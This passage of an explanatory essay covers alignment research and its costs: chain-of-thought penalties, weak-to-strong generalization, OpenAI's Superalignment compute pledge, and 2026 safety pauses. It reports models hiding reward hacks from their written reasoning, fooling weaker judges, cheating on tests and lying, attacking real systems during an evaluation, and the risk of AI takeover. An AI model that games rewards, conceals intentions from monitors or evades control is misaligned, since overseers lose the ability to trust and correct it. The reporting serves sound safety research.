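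Google reported evidence against the second assumption in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been acting on a model's written reasoning during training. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those solution features track the true number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

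In a comparable run where the training signal did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of the model's hacks continued at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty is the likely cause. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model.

The penalty also differed from process supervision as Lightman and colleagues practised it. Their labelers judged whether each step was mathematically correct. A wrong step is hard to hide when the model has to show its work, but an intention to cheat is much easier to leave out. Google's result therefore doesn't show that grading mathematical steps is harmful, but it undermines the word "inherently", because a reward applied to reasoning can change what the model writes without improving what it does.

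AI developers now generally try not to base training rewards on a model's chain of thought. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a 2026 Redwood Research post, criticised Anthropic for a technical error that exposed about 8% of its models' chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and made the author less confident that these models' reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave. The post praised OpenAI, whose researchers had argued in 2023 for rewarding the chain of thought, for apparently avoiding training on it.

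### Weak supervisors for strong models

Process supervision still needs someone who can recognise a wrong step. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from the Superalignment team, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the supervisor often can't do this. Because nobody could yet test this with people and superhuman models, they used a small model to supervise a large one.

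The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, and have it label new examples. Some of its labels are wrong.
2. Train a large model on those flawed labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. This is the strong ceiling.

The hope is that the large model already understands the task from its pretraining, so that the labels only need to indicate which task to do. Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

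PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling − weak performance)

If the small model scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the large model trained on weak labels scores 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A PGR of zero means that the large model did no better than its supervisor.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Across 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering ethical questions, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the larger model could recover more than 40% of the gap when its supervisor was close to it in size, but it recovered almost none with the weakest supervisors.

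The worst results came from predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the job of a reward model in RLHF. There the strong model usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. In the example above, a PGR of 10% would mean that a model capable of 90% scored 63%. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

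Part of the problem is that the strong model learns its supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. The researchers' main remedy was a confidence loss, an extra term in training that rewards the strong model for being confident in its own predictions. If the weak label is "true" but the strong model gives "false" a fairly high probability, the label pushes the model towards "true" and the extra term pushes it back towards "false". On the language tasks, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it slightly hurt the performance of smaller students.

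No remedy worked in every setting. Passing supervision through models of intermediate size, each supervising the next, helped in chess but not in reward modelling. Extra training on the text of ChatGPT conversations, without the preference labels, improved the PGR for reward modelling by 10–20 points.

Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why the results may be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so human errors would be easier for them to copy than a small model's errors were in these experiments. The strong models' pretraining data also included human-level work on similar tasks, whereas superhuman abilities may be harder to bring out. The researchers checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. They described the methods as proofs of concept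 and did not recommend using them yet.

The paper's main text does not call the unrecovered gap an alignment tax. The gap looks like a performance tax in that a developer limited to weak labels gets a model that does less than it could. It is a competitive disadvantage only if a rival can train on something else, such as profits or whether a program runs, without caring whether the model does what people intended. Reaching the ceiling requires correct labels, which no competitor would have on truly superhuman tasks. A shortfall in a reward model may leave the assistant trained on it just as capable but less aligned.

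Theoretical work later clarified where the gap comes from. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the strong model's errors and traces the main limits to the weak model's quality and the training objective. The weak model has to be accurate and well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right, and the strong model should not train too long on the weak model's labels. For tasks with numerical outputs, the paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model's error is lower than the weak model's by at least the amount the two disagree.

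Burns and colleagues did not settle whether a reward model trained on weak labels would remain reliable under reinforcement learning. The debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues are discouraging, because without a critic their model learned to fool its weaker judge.

### The cost of checkable answers and readable reasoning

OpenAI researchers later named two more costs. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues described the legibility tax in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). When they trained a model only for correct answers on grade-school mathematics, its accuracy rose but its solutions became harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging them.

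The researchers then rewarded the model for solutions that were correct and that also convinced a smaller model, the verifier. They trained a second, "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that would fool the verifier, and retrained the verifier to resist them. The first model's solutions stayed about as easy to check as before training, but its accuracy rose only about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone, a shortfall called the legibility tax. Unlike the 2023 work on process supervision, this experiment trained the model that writes the solutions and compared it with one trained only for correct answers, and the tax was positive.

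In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable by not training directly on its chain of thought. The loss can include capability, because a modest amount of such training made their models more capable.

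## 2023 to 2026: The 20% compute pledge, the departures and what came after

The weak-to-strong experiments came from a team that OpenAI had promised a large amount of computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published on 5 July, gave the team four years to solve the "core technical challenges" of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Leike.

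### What the pledge left open

OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. The words "to date" fixed the amount as of July 2023. Leike told Filan (2023), in the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the secured compute included everything OpenAI had access to or had on order. As OpenAI bought more chips, the pledged amount would become a smaller share of its total compute.

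The wording also doesn't specify how fast OpenAI would spend the pledged compute. Alignment could get a fifth of the 2023 chips for all four years, or a fifth of one year's computation spread over four. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI had 100 chips in the first year and doubled its fleet every year.

| Year | Chips in the fleet | Share if alignment gets 20 chips each year | Share if alignment gets 5 chips each year |
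|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| All four | 1,500 chip-years | 5.3% | 1.3% |

Either schedule fits the sentence OpenAI published, and neither gives alignment a fifth of the company's computation over the period.

OpenAI also promised the compute to the problem, not specifically to the new team, and expected "many teams to contribute". Leike similarly told Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, that his team might develop a method and another team that was good at scaling things up might use much of the compute on it.

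### What Leike wanted it for

Leike told Filan that the strategy was to "turn compute into alignment". A critique model can write many critiques of the same answer and show the evaluator the best one, so more computation improves supervision. OpenAI had also used GPT-4 to write an explanation of every neuron in the much older GPT-2, and more computation would extend that work to larger models. The biggest use of computation would come last, when OpenAI could run many copies of an automated alignment researcher. Leike didn't think any existing method was ready to run at scale.

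He said OpenAI chose 20% because it was large enough to show that the company was serious. He thought it was the largest single investment in alignment so far, and plausibly more than all the others combined. With a much larger share, people would have doubted that OpenAI could still train frontier models, so the needs of capabilities work limited the size of the pledge.

Leike didn't know whether 20% would be enough. He thought the team might need much less or might have to ask for more, and he was confident it could get more if it had a good plan for using it. He told Wiblin that "we've mostly won" if asking for more chips is all that's left to do.

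One of Wiblin's listeners asked sceptically whether OpenAI, though it might be investing more in alignment, was increasing its investment in capabilities by much more. Leike replied that the right comparison was with earlier spending on alignment, and that the increase was a lot more than threefold. That is a fair way to measure effort, but it doesn't answer the listener's worry. Leike had chosen a four-year deadline because AI might improve very quickly, and if it does, alignment research has to keep up with capabilities.

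Leike wanted to automate 99% or more of alignment research while giving the AI system only short, self-contained tasks, so that it would not need long-run goals. Filan doubted that this was possible, because choosing the next project requires a view of the whole problem. Leike answered that people could describe the broader aim in the prompt and judge each suggestion as it came, without waiting years for the outcome. He conceded that a system trained this way might be less capable than one trained on final results, but he had already argued that such a performance tax would be tolerable in this kind of system.

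### The team's last months

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever voted to fire him, but after the staff rebelled he said he regretted it. Altman returned and Sutskever left the board. In mid-May 2024 OpenAI announced that Sutskever was leaving the company, and Leike resigned the same week.

On 17 May Leike gave his reasons in a series of posts on X. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, that it was sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That day Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the ten-month-old team and would fold its work into broader research, according to Goldman (2024).

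Those events and Leike's complaint are on the record, but the details of the shortage come from anonymous sources. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a report for Fortune, cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. The team could ask for more between budget meetings, but the sources said senior managers routinely refused.

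One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% to 2% in each of the first three with most of the compute in the fourth. Five sources said access to compute became worse after the attempt to remove Altman, but one said the team had been short of it from the start. The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company, or both.

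OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already replied to Leike on X. In the reply as Kahn quotes it, they thanked Leike, said that safety work had to rise to match the stakes of each new model, and called for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, but did not address the compute.

According to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* reported in 2026 that the team got only around 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. If that is right, the team received less than it would have even under the 5%-a-year reading of the pledge. In May 2024, OpenAI could still have argued that most of the compute was due later, since the four years run until July 2027, but the team that was supposed to work out how to use it no longer existed.

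Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers who had left in the preceding months, and in August Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. Leike moved to Anthropic, a rival developer. Irving and Christiano, two of the inventors of debate, had left OpenAI years earlier.

### Cheap per model, but unfunded

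InstructGPT's final training runs had used under 2% as much computation as GPT-3's original training. The Superalignment team's experience suggests that even a small percentage can be hard to get, because the development tax comes out of a budget that products also draw on. When chips are scarce, running an alignment experiment means giving up whatever else the company could have done with those chips that quarter.

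RLHF did well in that competition because it made the product better. Leike told Filan that its success had made AI companies more eager to fund alignment research, since it made models "a lot more commercially valuable". Research on supervising superhuman systems offers no such return in the next quarter. Leike had counted the automated researcher's lack of customers as an advantage, but it also makes the work harder to justify in a budget meeting. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its share.

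Any total of OpenAI's spending on alignment should include work done outside the Superalignment team, which makes the company's record look more favourable. Leike said in 2023 that the work of aligning current models had moved from his old team to many others, and that it probably occupied more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. The Superalignment team had about 20. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, considered the case for moving the team's researchers into the wider research organisation, although he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

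This reading makes OpenAI's total effort look better, but it does less to show that the company kept its pledge. The 2023 announcement described the new team's work as additional to improving the safety of models like ChatGPT, so RLHF for ChatGPT doesn't count towards the 20%. Work by other teams on superintelligence would count, but there are no published accounts that outsiders could use to add it up.

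### Leike and Christiano in 2026

Leike has become more optimistic since leaving. In *Alignment is not solved*, a post of 22 January 2026, he wrote that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". Early in 2025 he had been nervous, because models trained heavily with reinforcement learning were cheating on tests and lying. Anthropic then measured its models with automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Its models improved markedly on this measure within six months, and fairly simple changes to the training data produced much of the gain.

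He limited the claim to the current "easy mode", in which people can still read the models' work. His team had made little progress on hard tasks without clear right answers, despite spending a good part of 2025 on them. He hoped to work around this, since researchers can measure progress in several areas of alignment, for example by the share of the performance gap that a weakly supervised model recovers.

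Leike's post also gives a rough idea of how much alignment researchers were already gaining from compute used to run AI tools. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If output is proportional to headcount, this means they thought the tools made each remaining researcher at least 11–33% more productive. In 2023 Leike had hoped for a factor of 100 or 1,000. AI agents improved rapidly in the year after the poll, so the gain is probably larger now.

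A commenter warned that if copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same subtle error of judgement. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. The research involves too many such judgements for people to check them all, and using more computation to run more copies would produce more work with the same flaw.

Christiano is much more worried about the near future. He led alignment research at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). In Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover, he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could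 not stop them.

In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano spoke for himself and not for OpenAI. He put the risk of a takeover within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He thought no single current approach had more than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

Christiano also described a risk of delay that Leike's three taxes don't highlight. If a company builds a very powerful system and holds it back for safety reasons, someone may steal the system or the methods behind it. The company then loses its lead and the world gets the dangerous system anyway. He therefore wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets, which would reduce this risk if they slow down later.

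Leike and Christiano disagree more about how much time is left than about method. Leike wants a trustworthy automated researcher to work out how to align superintelligence, and Christiano told Patel he also hopes AI systems will find the solution while AI is improving rapidly. Computing power will be most valuable for building still stronger models during that same period, so the budget conflict of 2024 would return on a larger scale.

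### What OpenAI says it now pays

OpenAI still aims to automate research, but it has changed the schedule and now puts a general researcher ahead of one built for alignment. In 2023 Leike wanted the automated alignment researcher mostly finished within three years. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which could also do alignment research.

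OpenAI also gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. In announcing the grant, OpenAI argued that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute. Leike had said his team was struggling to get compute for this kind of research.

The company's most concrete figures on cost date from August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. During a security evaluation, OpenAI's models had attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an upcoming model, Astra, showed signs of reaching OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release,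 and in mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold, according to Liu (2026) of the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

Liu also reports OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computation as the monitored models use to produce output in training runs and tests. This figure is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. It measures computation added to particular development runs to monitor today's models, not computation for research on how to align stronger ones. Monitoring's share of a whole training run is also below 20%, because the estimate leaves out the computation that updates the model.

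OpenAI kept using its chips during the pause. In the week after the company moved Astra into more secure systems, the chips allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2% and the allocation to other classes rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Much of what OpenAI lost was therefore time on its strongest models. That matters when rivals keep going, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to pause. OpenAI's quarterly revenue had just risen to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's exceeded $11.5 billion. Some observers suspected that OpenAI was using safety to explain disappointing training runs, and Liu notes that outsiders can hardly tell whether it was.

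On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed a way to share such burdens. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the post, OpenAI described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind.

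OpenAI's leaders are now applying the 2018 argument about competitiveness to their own business. If every leading developer had to meet the same safety requirements, a careful company would lose less to its rivals, even if the safeguards still cost as much. The proposal would not itself reserve computing power for alignment research, but a company that could not pass a limit without better safeguards would have a commercial reason to pay for them. The strength of that reason depends on where the first limit lies and what counts as passing it, and OpenAI has specified neither.
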